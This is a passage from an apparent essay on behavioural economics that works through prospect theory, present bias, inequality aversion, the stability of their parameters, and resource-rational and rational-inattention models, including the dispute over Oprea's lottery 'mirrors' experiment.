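
Kahneman and Tversky's correction changes what people value and how they weigh probabilities. In the 1992 version, people assign a value v to each gain or loss x, measured from a reference point that is usually their present position:

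v(x) = x^k for gains, and v(x) = −λ × (−x)^k for losses.

The number λ (lambda) measures loss aversion, or how much more a loss hurts than an equal gain pleases. The exponent k, when it is below 1, makes each further dollar of gain or loss matter less than the one before. People also replace each probability p with a decision weight

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

which, when γ (gamma) is below 1, overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. In a gamble with one possible gain and one possible loss, they multiply each value by its weight and add. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were k = 0.88, λ = 2.25, and γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

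With these numbers, a gain of $110 has a value of 62.58 and a loss of $100 has a value of −129.47. A probability of one half gets a weight of 0.4206 for the gain and 0.4540 for the loss. The bet that Rabin's theorem concerns is therefore worth

0.4206 × 62.58 − 0.4540 × 129.47 = −32.46,

and the person refuses it. Loss aversion does nearly all the work. With λ = 1 and everything else unchanged, the bet would be worth about +0.2 and she would just accept it. An experiment on Rabin's paradox that Wakker (2019) reports agrees with this, since it found that the reference point mattered and that probability weighting contributed nothing.

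Refusing the small bet no longer implies absurd choices about larger ones. This person needs a possible gain of about 2.74 times the possible loss at every size of bet, so about $274 to risk $100 and about $2,740 to risk $1,000. The woman in Rabin's theorem would refuse to risk $1,000 however large the prize.

The weights also explain the choices that Kahneman and Tversky observed in their small version of Allais's problem. Raising the chance of a prize from 99% to 100% adds 0.088 to its weight, while raising it from 33% to 34% adds 0.005. The same percentage point counts about seventeen times as much when it makes the prize certain. With the 1992 numbers, the theory predicts both majority choices.

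In the version with millions, however, the theory predicts B, while many people choose A. To someone with k = 0.88, $5 million is worth about 4.1 times as much as $1 million, and a 10% chance of it has a weight of 0.19, which is more than enough to outweigh the 1% risk of getting nothing. For the theory to predict A, the value of money would have to level off faster at large sums. A single set of numbers can therefore fit a good range of bets, but not all of them.

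Setting γ = 1 turns the decision weights back into probabilities, and setting λ = 1 removes loss aversion. If k = 1 as well, the person simply maximises expected money. But these settings do not recover the usual expected utility model, in which utility depends on total wealth, because prospect theory still measures everything from a reference point. Botond Kőszegi and Rabin closed this gap in 2006 by adding gains and losses to ordinary utility. If m is the ordinary utility of an outcome c, and r is the reference point, then

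U(c) = m(c) + η × (m(c) − m(r)) for gains, and U(c) = m(c) + ηλ × (m(c) − m(r)) for losses,

where η (eta) measures how much gains and losses matter. With η = 0 only ordinary utility remains.

Kőszegi and Rabin also proposed that people's reference point is what they recently expected to get. Without some rule of this kind, a theorist could pick the reference point after seeing the behaviour and explain too much. Kanazawa cites gamblers who win early in the evening and then play more boldly, as if they were risking the casino's money. He calls this exception an epicycle on an epicycle. A defender can reply that the winners do not yet think of the money as their own, so losing it feels like a smaller gain. That is plausible, but it is a prediction only if the theorist can say beforehand how long a gambler takes to get used to the money.

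### Present bias

Economists usually assume that people discount the future exponentially, which means that each further period of delay multiplies the value of a benefit by the same number, δ (delta). O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, argue against this assumption much as Rabin used his theorem to argue against expected utility. Suppose Johnny cares 1% more about his well-being today than tomorrow. If he discounts exponentially, his well-being a year from now counts for 0.99^365 ≈ 0.026 as much as today's, so he values today's about 40 times as much, and nobody is that impatient.

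A difference of 0.1% a day seems more plausible for next year, since it gives a yearly factor of 0.694, and economists do find people who discount next year about that much. But exponential discounting applies the same factor between any two consecutive years, so Johnny would also have to value his eighth year from now at only 0.69 of his seventh. People do not seem to distinguish nearly so sharply between distant years.

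The correction adds one number, β. (It has nothing to do with the β in the noisy-choice formula.) A benefit x periods away gets the weight

D(0) = 1, and D(x) = β × δ^x for x > 0.

With β = 1, this is exponential discounting. A β below 1 reduces the weight of everything later than now by the same proportion, and each further period of delay reduces it only by the usual factor δ.

Suppose a chore causes a man 10 units of unpleasantness if he does it on Tuesday and 12 if he leaves it until Wednesday. He multiplies all future unpleasantness by 0.7 (β = 0.7), however far off it is (δ = 1). On Monday he therefore weighs the two days at 7 and 8.4, and plans to do the chore on Tuesday. On Tuesday, doing it immediately counts as 10 and waiting still counts as 8.4, so he puts it off. An exponential discounter would never change his mind like this without new information.

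If he knows his own weakness, he may commit himself on Monday, for example by promising a friend. If he does not, he can go on planning to start tomorrow for a very long time. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that real people predict hundreds of times that they will begin a diet the next day and are wrong each time, which neither an exponential discounter nor a self-aware procrastinator would do.

Economists can easily misuse this correction. The discount applies to utility, but most experiments on impatience have offered money. Someone who can borrow or draw on savings does not have to spend money on the day she receives it, so her choice between $20 today and $22 next month need not reflect her impatience. When Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger compared money with tedious work in the same study, they found present bias only for the work. O'Donoghue and Rabin also warn economists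 against treating every commitment as a sign of present bias. A shopper who buys small packets of snacks may be protecting herself from temptation, or she may repeatedly underestimate how many she will want.

### Aversion to inequality

The third correction concerns selfishness. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the proposal. If she rejects it, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about her own money should accept a single cent, but responders often reject offers below two or three dollars.

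Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 that people dislike inequality, and dislike it most when they are the ones behind. For two players with payoffs x (one's own) and y (the other's),

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0).

Here *a* measures how much it bothers a person to have less than the other, and *b* measures how much it bothers her to have more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that *b* is no larger than *a* and lies between 0 and 1. If *a* and *b* are both 0, the person is selfish.

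An offer of s dollars out of 10, where s is less than 5, gives the responder a utility of s − a × (10 − 2s), and rejecting it gives her 0. She therefore accepts if s is at least 10a / (1 + 2a). This minimum is $2.50 for a = 0.5 and $3.33 for a = 1. A proposer with b above 0.5 offers half even if he knows she would accept less, because each dollar he hands over reduces the inequality by two dollars.

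The model also explains why people who reject unfair offers in this game put up with very unequal results in markets. If several proposers compete to make a deal with one responder, she ends up with nearly everything. A losing proposer may hate that, but he cannot prevent it, because someone else will make the generous offer. Fehr and Schmidt could therefore attribute the difference between fair and unfair outcomes to the rules of the games, without assuming that people become greedier when they enter a market.

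### Rabin's rule and Thaler's looser programme

These corrections are what Rabin (2013), in *An Approach to Incorporating Psychology into Economics*, calls "portable extensions of existing models", the form he recommends for all such work. The new model should have a parameter that gives the old model at one value and the new psychological assumption at another. In present bias, for example, β = 1 gives the old model and β < 1 adds the bias. The new model should also be defined for every situation in which the old one makes predictions. In the simplest case, a correction is therefore one added number that economists can use in any existing application.

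Under the rule, a theorist who measures loss aversion in bets has to accept its implications for insurance, house sales and wage bargaining, even where they are wrong. The rule also lets economists use data to choose between the models. If people do not have present bias, estimates of β should be near 1. Rabin (2013), in *Incorporating Limited Rationality into Economics*, presents such changes as imperfect, gradual improvements that keep the breadth and precision of the older theory.

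Berg and Gigerenzer regard the same history as a "repair program", in which economists protect the idea that people weigh and add by changing what they assume people weigh. Portability makes a correction easier to test, but it does not answer this criticism, because a portable correction can still misdescribe how people think.

Thaler defends keeping the old model on different grounds. He says economists have been using one theory for two jobs, working out the best choice and predicting the actual one, and compares this to using a hammer both to pound nails and to apply paint. He keeps expected utility theory as the standard for how people should choose under risk and uses prospect theory to describe how they do choose. He also compares *homo economicus* to the objects in a vacuum that physics students study first. Physicists acknowledge that air exists and account for it later.

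His best practical evidence concerns retirement saving. When new employees at one American company had to fill in a form to join the pension plan, 49% joined within a year. Once the company enrolled everyone who did not opt out, 86% were in the plan after a year. Filling in a form takes little effort compared with decades of tax relief and employer contributions, so a rational saver should hardly care which rule applies.

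Present bias can explain the change. O'Donoghue and Rabin showed in 1999 that someone who overestimates her future willpower may keep putting off even a small effort that would benefit her a lot. Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi used the same idea in their Save More Tomorrow scheme, in which employees agree now to raise their saving rate at their next pay rise. The delay makes agreeing easier for people with present bias, and because the extra saving comes out of a pay rise, their take-home pay doesn't fall. At the first company they studied, saving rates more than tripled in three years.

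Raj Chetty and colleagues compared such effects with those of tax incentives, using Danish records with 41 million yearly observations of individuals. When workers moved to an employer that paid considerably more into their pensions, employer payments rose by an average of 5.64% of pay, and the workers cut their own contributions by only 0.56 percentage points. When the government reduced the tax subsidy for well-off savers, most of them did nothing, and the roughly 20% who responded moved their money to other accounts. A dollar of subsidy produced about one cent of new saving. A finance ministry using the uncorrected model would have expected the subsidy to produce much more new saving and would have overlooked the design of the pension plan.

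This is a real success for the behavioural approach, but it is not due entirely to Rabin's rule. Thaler compares behavioural theories to engineering, as a set of practical improvements, and admits that the long list of biases gives theorists "a dangerously large number of degrees of freedom". He defends the list by saying that there is evidence for each bias, whereas traditional economists have often explained awkward facts by transaction costs that nobody measured. The comparison is fair, but economists cannot predict which of two opposing biases will be stronger in a new case just from evidence that both exist. Using three portable parameters instead of a list of forty biases would leave theorists much less room to choose.

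Chetty would add psychology case by case, wherever it improves a prediction or a policy. Angner (2019), in *We're all behavioral economists now*, replies that behavioural economists have recommended this all along, and quotes Rabin as calling most mainstream economic assumptions "great". This makes the position easy to accept, but it also means the position gives little guidance about when to add a correction and when to stop.

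### How stable the numbers are

A correction generalises only as far as its parameters do. If the loss-aversion parameter λ is 2.25 in one study and 1 in the next, economists can fit the model to each study but have not found a general fact about people.

The findings behind prospect theory have replicated well. In 2020 Kai Ruggeri and colleagues put Kahneman and Tversky's original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results matched the originals for 94% of the items, and 12 of the 13 theoretical contrasts held. The effects were often weaker than in 1979 and varied between countries. This is strong evidence that the patterns are real, but λ can differ a good deal between countries even when most people in each make the same choices.

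The usual figure for λ, 2.25, has a weak basis, though economists still use it in simulations of financial markets. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) point out in *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* that it was the median among 25 graduate students at elite American universities, who chose between hypothetical lotteries. They collected 607 estimates from 150 papers and found a median of 1.69 and a mean of 1.97, with 93.9% of the estimates above 1. In the published version (2024), they put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

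Other researchers got lower figures from narrower sets of studies. Neumann and Böckenholt (2014) examined 109 estimates from research on consumers' choice of brands and reported 1.49 in a basic analysis and 1.73 in a fuller one. Walasek and colleagues (2018) took published experiments with gambles, fitted the same model to the raw data from each, and got 19 estimates with an average of 1.31.

The differences matter in practice. The last column below shows the gain a person would need before taking a bet with an even chance of losing $100, with the other parameters kept at their 1992 values.

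| Source | Evidence | λ | Gain needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman (1992) | 25 students | 2.25 | $274 |
| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates, many fields | 1.955 | $234 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 109 estimates, brand choice | 1.49 to 1.73 | $172 to $203 |
| Walasek and colleagues | 19 re-estimates, gambles | 1.31 | $148 |

All of these people would refuse to risk $100 to win $110. A more serious doubt comes from three surveys with real stakes, which Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024) ran on a total of 3,000 people representative of the US population. About half were loss tolerant, meaning that they accepted gambles that would lose them money on average. Earlier studies had found that 70% to 90% of participants were loss averse, but most of those participants were students or other laboratory volunteers.

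Chapman and colleagues also found more loss aversion among people with high cognitive ability, which helps explain why students show so much of it. This finding fits badly with the idea that loss aversion is a simple mental error that cleverer people avoid. If most studies sampled the same kind of person, averaging more estimates cannot make the result representative of the wider population. A model with a single λ of about 2 may describe university students fairly well but be wrong about half of the voters or shoppers an economist wants to predict.

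Estimates of present bias disagree in a similar way. Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2021) examined 220 estimates from 28 articles that used one experimental method, in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. The average β was about 0.95, only slightly below 1. Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2021) included other methods and found an average of 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards. Both groups found signs that researchers were more likely to report results showing present bias. After correcting for this, Cheung and colleagues still found present bias, though less of it, with β at 0.87.

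Some of this variation could arise even if people's impatience is stable. Money is a poor measure of present bias for the reason already given, and estimates also depend on the length of the period treated as one decision. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a person who makes 30 daily decisions, each with a small present bias. An economist who has only monthly totals and treats the month as one decision will estimate a very large bias, and will then predict badly how the person would choose between a benefit now and one next month.

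Other models may also describe impatience better than β-δ does. Ericson (2018) treats present bias as a special case of a wider class of "present-focused preferences", and says that researchers now ask which alternative best explains the departures from exponential discounting, rather than whether exponential discounting is accurate. The evidence that people depart from exponential discounting in a known direction is therefore much stronger than the evidence that β-δ has the right form.

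### The dispute over refitting

The sharpest complaint about unstable parameters is Ken Binmore and Avner Shaked's critique of inequality aversion. Their paper circulated for several years before the *Journal of Economic Behavior & Organization* published it in 2010, with a reply from Fehr and Schmidt.

Binmore and Shaked accepted fitting a model to existing experiments, but argued that before anyone applies it elsewhere, its creators should fix the parameters, state where it is supposed to work and test it on new data. They accused Fehr and Schmidt of using different parameters for different sets of data. Berg and Gigerenzer, who side with Binmore and Shaked, add that if every participant may have her own values of a and b, the model can fit many experiments without predicting any better than its rivals.

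In 1999 Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of a and b that roughly matched behaviour in ultimatum games, rather than estimating a separate pair of numbers for each participant. They set a at 0 for 30% of people, 0.5 for 30%, 1 for 30% and 4 for 10%, and b at 0 for 30%, 0.25 for 30% and 0.6 for 40%. They then used this distribution to predict behaviour in other games, including markets and contributions to a common fund. In later papers on employment contracts they assumed just two types, with about 60% of people selfish and 40% strongly averse to inequality.

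Binmore and Shaked saw this as changing the parameters. Fehr and Schmidt replied that the criticism was unfounded. They said that this was a simplification to make harder games solvable, and that the 40% matched the share of people with a high b in the original distribution.

Fehr and Schmidt have the stronger case on whether they refitted the model each time, since they carried one distribution from game to game. But Binmore and Shaked are right that this was a weak test. Ultimatum games only loosely constrain the distribution. A proposer who offers half may be generous or may fear rejection, so his offer is weak evidence about b. Fehr and Schmidt also knew the results of many of the other experiments when they chose the numbers, so the model did not strictly predict those results.

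Mariana Blanco, Dirk Engelmann and Hans-Theo Normann later ran a test closer to the one Binmore and Shaked wanted. In a study published in 2011, they used two simple games to measure a and b for each participant, then had the same people play other games, including one about contributing to a common fund. The model predicted the group's overall behaviour fairly well but was poor at predicting which individuals would be generous. An economist could still use it to forecast average behaviour in a new market, but would learn much less about what a particular person cares about from her measured a and b.

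## The case for optimisation under the cost of thinking

Prospect theory, present bias and inequality aversion each add a few parameters to the rational-agent model, and none of these corrections explains the others. Supporters of resource rationality trace many biases to a single cause, the cost of thinking. If they are right, theorists could derive corrections from a model of that cost instead of adding them one by one.

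Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths set out this view in a 2020 article called "Resource-Rational Analysis". In the original model a person picks the best option. In theirs she uses the best method of picking, and the value of a method h is

V(h) = expected utility of the choice that h leads to − expected cost of using h.

Suppose a new employee has to choose one of a dozen pension funds. Taking the first fund on the list has an expected utility of 6 and requires no time or effort. Skimming the fees gives her 8 but requires time and effort worth 1, and reading every prospectus gives her 9 but requires time and effort worth 4. Skimming is the best method, with a net value of 7, although it will often lead her to a fund that is not the best one. An economist who ignored the time and effort of reading would call that choice a mistake.

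Herbert Simon had argued since the 1950s that people's limits shape their reasoning. As Fleig-Goldstein (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in Cognitive Science*, Simon held that people reason until they run out of time or capacity, with no guarantee that they have used either well. Lieder and Griffiths make the bolder assumption that people use both about as well as anyone could, and its appeal depends on how much it can explain.

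### Why a mind might dwell on disasters

To calculate an expected utility exactly, a person would have to consider every possible outcome, and most real decisions have far too many. She might instead imagine a few outcomes and average their utilities. Suppose an option has a 99% chance of a small benefit, with a utility of 1, and a 1% chance of a disaster, with a utility of −1,000. Its expected utility is −9.01, so she should avoid it. But if she imagines ten outcomes, each drawn according to its true probability, she will miss the disaster about 90% of the time and conclude that the option is worth taking.

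Lieder, Ming Hsu and Griffiths showed that she would do better to imagine extreme outcomes more often than they occur, and then give each of them less weight to compensate. In a simple version of their rule, her chance of imagining an outcome o is proportional to

P(o) × |U(o) − average utility|.

For the disaster this is 0.01 × 990.99 ≈ 9.91, and for the small benefit it is 0.99 × 10.01 ≈ 9.91, so she imagines each of them half the time. If she imagines ten outcomes, she now misses the disaster only about once in a thousand attempts. If five of the ten are disasters, and she gives each disaster 1/99 the weight of each benefit, her estimate is exactly −9.01.

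The compensation works less well when she imagines only a few outcomes. The disaster's true probability is 1%, but its average weight across all the sets of outcomes she might imagine is 1.4% if she imagines ten outcomes, 7.4% if she imagines four and 25.5% if she imagines two. Tversky and Kahneman built the overweighting of small probabilities into their formula because people's choices showed it, whereas here it is a side effect of a good procedure. Unlike their formula, the procedure also implies that people should overweight rare disasters more when they are in a hurry.

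One difficulty is that the rule uses the average utility, which is what she is trying to find out. A real mind would need a rough substitute, such as a better memory for shocking events. Works in Progress suggests that this habit may have worked well when people heard few reports of disasters, but that modern media supply so many that it now produces too much bias. That is plausible, but it also lets a defender explain any amount of overweighting by choosing the environment to which the habit was adapted.

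### When it pays not to look

Economists have developed a similar idea under the name rational inattention, which Christopher Sims introduced. A person can learn more about her options before choosing, but she pays for what she learns. Sims measured the amount learned by the fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If she gives one of two possibilities a probability p, the entropy is

H = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p),

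which is 0.693 when p is one half and 0 when she is certain.

Suppose one of two pension funds is worth 2 to a saver and the other 1, and she has no idea at first which is which. Guessing gives her an expected utility of 1.5. If each unit of information costs her c = 1, finding out for certain would leave her with 2 − 0.693 ≈ 1.31, which is worse than guessing. Her best plan is to study the funds until she is 73% sure. This raises her expected utility to 1.73 and costs 0.11 in information, leaving her with 1.62.

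The noisy-choice formula with β = 1 also has her choosing the better of these funds 73% of the time. Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay explained the agreement in 2015, when they proved that a person with this kind of information cost chooses A with probability

P(A) = q × exp(U(A)/c) / (q × exp(U(A)/c) + (1 − q) × exp(U(B)/c)),

where q is the share of occasions on which she picks A overall. If she has no reason beforehand to favour either fund, q is one half and the formula is the noisy-choice rule with β = 1/c. A number that economists had added to fit people's mistakes thus becomes a measure of how cheap attention is.

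The two rules differ when she starts out thinking one fund is more likely to be better. Suppose she is initially 60% sure that A is better. If A is better, she picks it 87% of the time, but if B is better, she picks B only 52% of the time. Under noisy choice with β = 1, she would pick the better fund 73% of the time in both cases. If she starts out at least 73% sure of A, she learns nothing and always picks it, because no amount of information is worth the effort of getting it.

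This looks much like the behaviour of the Danish savers in Chetty's study, most of whom ignored a change in their tax subsidy. Procrastination could also explain that behaviour, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

### An imprecise sense of amounts

Mel Win Khaw, Ziang Li and Michael Woodford (2021) proposed that people have only an imprecise sense of how large a sum of money is, even when they can see the figure, much as they do of how many dots are in a picture. When an amount seems unusually large, that impression is more likely to be too high than too low, so a sensible person adjusts her estimate towards the amounts she usually sees.

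If impressions follow a logarithmic scale, this adjustment shrinks ratios. An amount X that is X/C times as large as C will typically seem only (X/C)^s times as large, where s lies between 0 and 1 and is lower for a person with a less precise sense of amounts. Suppose she wants only to maximise expected money. She will be torn between a sure C and a chance p of X when p × (X/C)^s = 1, or

X/C = (1/p)^(1/s).

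With an even chance and s = 0.8, the ratio is 2.38. She therefore usually takes a sure $100 over an even chance of $200, and the possible prize would have to be about $238 to tempt her. With losses, the same mistake pushes her towards the gamble. An even chance of losing $200 seems less bad to her than a sure loss of $100, and would until the possible loss reached about $238.

One number accounts for both of these popular choices, which no value of β in the noisy-choice formula could do. The ratio is the same at every size of bet, so the model also avoids the absurd results in Rabin's theorem. Researchers can also check s against how consistently people choose. The imprecision that lowers s should also make a person answer the same question differently on different days, so less consistent people should be more averse to risk when the choices involve gains.

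But the model does not explain everything that prospect theory does. In the model, someone offered an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110 shrinks both amounts in the same way, so the gain still seems larger and she should usually accept. To explain why so many people refuse, a theorist has to add loss aversion or something like it.

Shubatt and Yang (2024) model the difficulty of comparing options. In their model, two options are easier to compare if they have similar features, or if one comes close to being better in every respect. They derive from this both apparent probability weighting and apparent hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that the β-δ model of present bias describes in a simple form. If they are right, two of the corrections that economists added separately have a common source.

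### Oprea's boxes

If prospect theory's patterns come from the difficulty of valuing a gamble, they should also appear when people value something that is equally hard to value but carries no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this idea in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*. He showed participants descriptions of sets of 100 boxes of money, such as 90 boxes that each held $25 and 10 that held nothing. In the lottery version, a participant would receive the contents of one box chosen at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a deterministic mirror, the participant would receive the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which in this example is $22.50 for certain.

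Participants valued each set by choosing between it and a series of increasing fixed amounts of money. A person who dislikes risk may reasonably value the lottery at $18, but anyone who values the mirror at $18 is giving up money.

Each participant valued twelve lotteries and their twelve mirrors. Eight lotteries tested what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. People tend to value a 10% chance of $25 at more than $2.50 and a 90% chance at less than $22.50, so they seek risk in the first case and avoid it in the second. With losses they do the reverse. Two other lotteries tested loss aversion by offering an even chance of losing a set amount, $10 in one and $15 in the other, or winning some larger amount.

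Among the 184 people in the main group, whom Oprea recruited online, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was about 80% as strong. The mirror of an even chance to lose $10 or win $14 pays $2 for certain, yet people often turned down such offers.

People who showed the pattern in one version also tended to show it in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. About 59% showed it at least as strongly in the mirrors as in the lotteries, while only 14% showed it in the lotteries alone. Three quarters said they had used the same or similar strategies for both.

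Oprea thinks people were avoiding the effort of setting the problem up properly. Bad arithmetic does not seem to be the explanation, because using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Changing how he asked for valuations altered the answers about four times as much as removing the risk did. But among 113 students playing for five times the money, the mirrors showed only 82% of the fourfold pattern and 54% of the loss aversion.

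Oprea concludes that much of what economists call a taste for or against risk consists of mistakes people make because lotteries are complex, and that policymakers should not treat it as something people want. He allows that these mistakes may be the best people can do given the effort thinking takes. His experiment does not test this, since people using poor shortcuts could have produced the same results.

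### Did the participants understand the mirrors?

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and found that 75% of his participants had made at least one error on the comprehension questions. The other 25% mostly valued the mirrors correctly and the lotteries as prospect theory predicts.

Uri Simonsohn, one of the critics, explained on the blog Data Colada how confusion could produce Oprea's result. Some people probably thought the mirrors were lotteries. Others may have answered more or less at random, and on a list from $0 to $25 random answers average about $12.50. That is far too much for 10 boxes of $25 and far too little for 90, so random answers look like the fourfold pattern. They would also produce the correlation, since a person who answers one set of questions at random will probably answer the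 other set at random too.

About 21% of Oprea's participants gave clearly incoherent answers, valuing a smaller chance of $25 above a larger one or making an equivalent error, compared with about 3% in earlier studies. The figure was 12.4% even among those who had made no comprehension errors. Sohn (2025), in *New Comment on Oprea (2024)*, also reports that people who avoided incoherent answers valued the mirrors much closer to their true worth.

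Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, first objected to the critics' use of medians. In the error-free group, the median valuation of the mirrors was close to correct, but the average still departed from the correct value in the direction of prospect theory on every task he checked. About 75% of the departures went that way. He also said the questions were meant to teach people the rules. Participants could try again until they were right, and errors on the mirror questions fell by more than half during the training. Only 10% gave answers suggesting they had mistaken mirrors for lotteries on all three questions that could reveal it. Finally, he said his argument relied on the direction of the mistakes and the correlation between a person's answers in the two versions, and did not require people to treat lotteries and mirrors identically.

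His point about teaching is good, because a person who gets the first question wrong and the last one right may well understand the task. The 75% figure is less convincing. If people choose at random from a list that runs evenly from $0 to $25, their answers to the fourfold questions will err in prospect theory's direction about 82% of the time, because more of the list lies on that side of the correct answer. A minority of careless participants could therefore produce both the lopsided errors and the shifted average.

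Early follow-ups that used simple choices between two options produced conflicting results. Oprea cites a 2023 study by Ferdinand Vieider in which people treated mirrors and lotteries almost identically, while Data Colada describes a study by George Wu, another of the critics, in which people treated the two quite differently.

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) ran the largest later test, several experiments with more than 4,000 people in total. Participants chose between a simple sum and either a gamble or a riskless payment that they had to work out. The simple sum was worth $1 more than the alternative half the time and $1 less the other half, so a person who always took the more valuable option would choose the simple sum 50% of the time.

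In the main experiment, some participants filled in a table before each choice, listing what each option could pay and with what probability. Others did this only after making all their choices. Another experiment with 1,200 people copied Oprea's format more closely, and half of them also saw reminders that the riskless tasks involved no risk. The percentages below show how often people took the simple sum.

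| Group | Risky tasks | Riskless tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Main experiment, tables after all choices | 76% | 64% |
| Main experiment, tables before each choice | 74% | 55% |
| Oprea's format, no reminder | 78% | 60% |
| Oprea's format, with reminder | 76% | 53% |
| Oprea's format, no comprehension errors | 81% | 49% |

People avoided the gambles about equally often in every group, but the matching behaviour in the riskless tasks nearly disappeared once people understood that there was no risk. The tables people filled in before each choice also show when they had mistaken a riskless task for a risky one. They took the simple sum 71% of the time when they had made this mistake and 53% of the time when they had not.

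Bernheim and colleagues also tested Oprea's defence of his training questions. In their main experiment, people who made errors in the training were more likely to misread the later tasks, even though they had received corrections. People who made no errors avoided gambles slightly more often than those who did, so the errors were not just a sign of lazy participants taking shortcuts everywhere. In Oprea's own data, however, prospect-theory behaviour in the lotteries increased with the number of errors.

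This was not an exact replication, because it used choices between two options and did not measure the fourfold pattern or loss aversion as Oprea had. But it makes his mirrors much weaker evidence that complexity causes the behaviour that prospect theory describes. A supporter of resource rationality can still say that people use shortcuts for gambles and calculate when they see that a problem has a correct answer. In one of the experiments, 82% of participants said they had calculated in the riskless tasks, compared with 48% in the risky ones. That explanation would preserve the general idea of resource rationality, but researchers could then no longer use the mirrors to learn which shortcuts people use for gambles.

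### Weak responses to incentives

Benjamin Enke, Thomas Graeber, Oprea and Jeffrey Yang looked for a different sign that thinking takes effort. Suppose a man's best plan is to save $100 a month when interest rates are low and $300 when they are high. If he is unsure of his calculations, he may shift his answers towards a safe-looking figure, say $200. If he shifts them 40% of the way, he will save $140 and $260, so his saving rises by $120 instead of $200. Enke and his co-authors call this weaker response behavioural attenuation. In a paper first circulated in 2024, they reported it across a wide range of economic decisions and found that people who were less certain of their answers generally responded less.

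This is probably the approach's most useful idea for a finance ministry, because it applies to taxes, wages and interest rates as well as to gambles. It also predicts that people will react too weakly to changes in either direction, whereas a list of opposing biases doesn't predict which way they will err.

However, Bernheim and colleagues found that less confident people responded less to changes in the riskless tasks but more to changes in the risky ones. When asked why they lacked confidence, participants gave a main reason that suggested a possible bad decision, such as not understanding the options, in 52% of the riskless choices but only about a fifth of the risky ones. Many people who had taken a gamble were unsure simply because they might lose it. A low confidence score is therefore poor evidence that someone found a gamble hard to think about.

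### Can a suitable cost make anything optimal?

Critics of optimality models complain more generally that any behaviour is optimal if we assume that the thinking behind it takes no time or effort and that every other way of thinking takes an enormous amount. In "Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience" (2012), Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis argued that psychologists who model the mind as an ideal reasoner have so much freedom in choosing the reasoner's assumptions and goals that they can fit almost any result. Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed research on perception in 2018 and found many ways in which people fall short of the ideal. They thought researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and try to describe how it comes about.

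Fleig-Goldstein defends optimal models as a way of discovering people's limits. Researchers work out the ideal behaviour, compare it with what people do, and look for a limit that would explain the gap. They then add that limit to the model, work out the new ideal behaviour and repeat the comparison. Astronomers found Neptune in a similar way, by asking what could explain the difference between Uranus's predicted and observed orbits.

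The main example is how people sort things into kinds, such as insects that sting and insects that do not. In 1990 the psychologist John Anderson described an ideal learner who considers every possible grouping of the insects seen so far. This is impractical because there are 115,975 ways to divide even ten insects into groups. Adam Sanborn and colleagues studied learners who keep only a limited number of groupings in mind, chosen at random, with more probable groupings more likely to be kept. Keeping 100 came close to the ideal, but keeping one matched people best. It reproduced two oddities in how people sort. Their answers depend on the order in which they see the examples, and they choose a grouping about as often as it is likely to be right, so they choose one with a 10% chance about 10% of the time.

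If memory is free, keeping one grouping is not the best strategy. Thomas Icard found in simulations that a learner who keeps ten groupings does slightly better. Keeping a second grouping is worthwhile only if the extra effort costs less than 1% to 2% of the difference between the payoffs for a right and a wrong answer. If the effort costs more, people's method of keeping one grouping is the best.

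But Icard did not measure the effort separately. He worked out how large its cost would have to be for people's behaviour to be optimal, which is what Bowers and Davis would expect a defender to do. Fleig-Goldstein says the next challenge for researchers is to put such costs into the theory and see whether it then predicts other behaviour better. Until someone does, the cost has much the same status as β in the noisy-choice formula.

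Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean gave a better answer to the critics in 2015. They assumed that people incur a cost to acquire information, and that the cost of a given kind of information does not depend on what is at stake. They then worked out which choices would contradict these assumptions, however large or small the cost.

One condition is that a person cannot gain by always replacing one choice with another. Suppose the saver picks fund A 40% of the time when it is better and 60% of the time when it is worse. She would do better by taking B whenever she now takes A, and vice versa. This switch would require no extra attention, so the cost of attention cannot explain her choices.

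The other condition compares decisions with different stakes. Suppose a woman answers questions of equal difficulty, some worth $1 for a correct answer and some worth $10. She gets 90% of the $1 questions right and 60% of the $10 questions, so she earns an average of 0.9 × $1 + 0.6 × $10 = $6.90 from one question of each kind. If she had swapped the attention she gave to each kind, she would have earned an average of 0.6 × $1 + 0.9 × $10 = $9.60. The total cost of her attention would have been the same, so no cost of attention can make her original behaviour optimal.

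Caplin and Dean proved that some cost of information can explain a set of choices if and only if the choices satisfy both conditions. The view that people use attention optimally is therefore falsifiable, as long as its defenders assume the same cost for every decision. If they can claim that high stakes also make thinking harder, the woman's behaviour counts as optimal again.

Specifying a particular cost of thinking makes the model easier to prove wrong. Under the entropy cost, a saver who starts with no idea which fund is better and a saver who starts 60% sure that it is A should both be right 73% of the time when they pick A. Few of the portable corrections predict a number this exactly before anyone has measured it.

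For these tests, the researcher has to know what each outcome is worth to the person and which option was better, and has to watch the person make the same kind of choice many times. Experimenters can arrange this in a laboratory with small payments, but nobody can do it for the worker deciding whether to save $300 a month. A defender who calls her decision optimal given the cost of thinking therefore faces no comparable test.

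### Deciding how much to think

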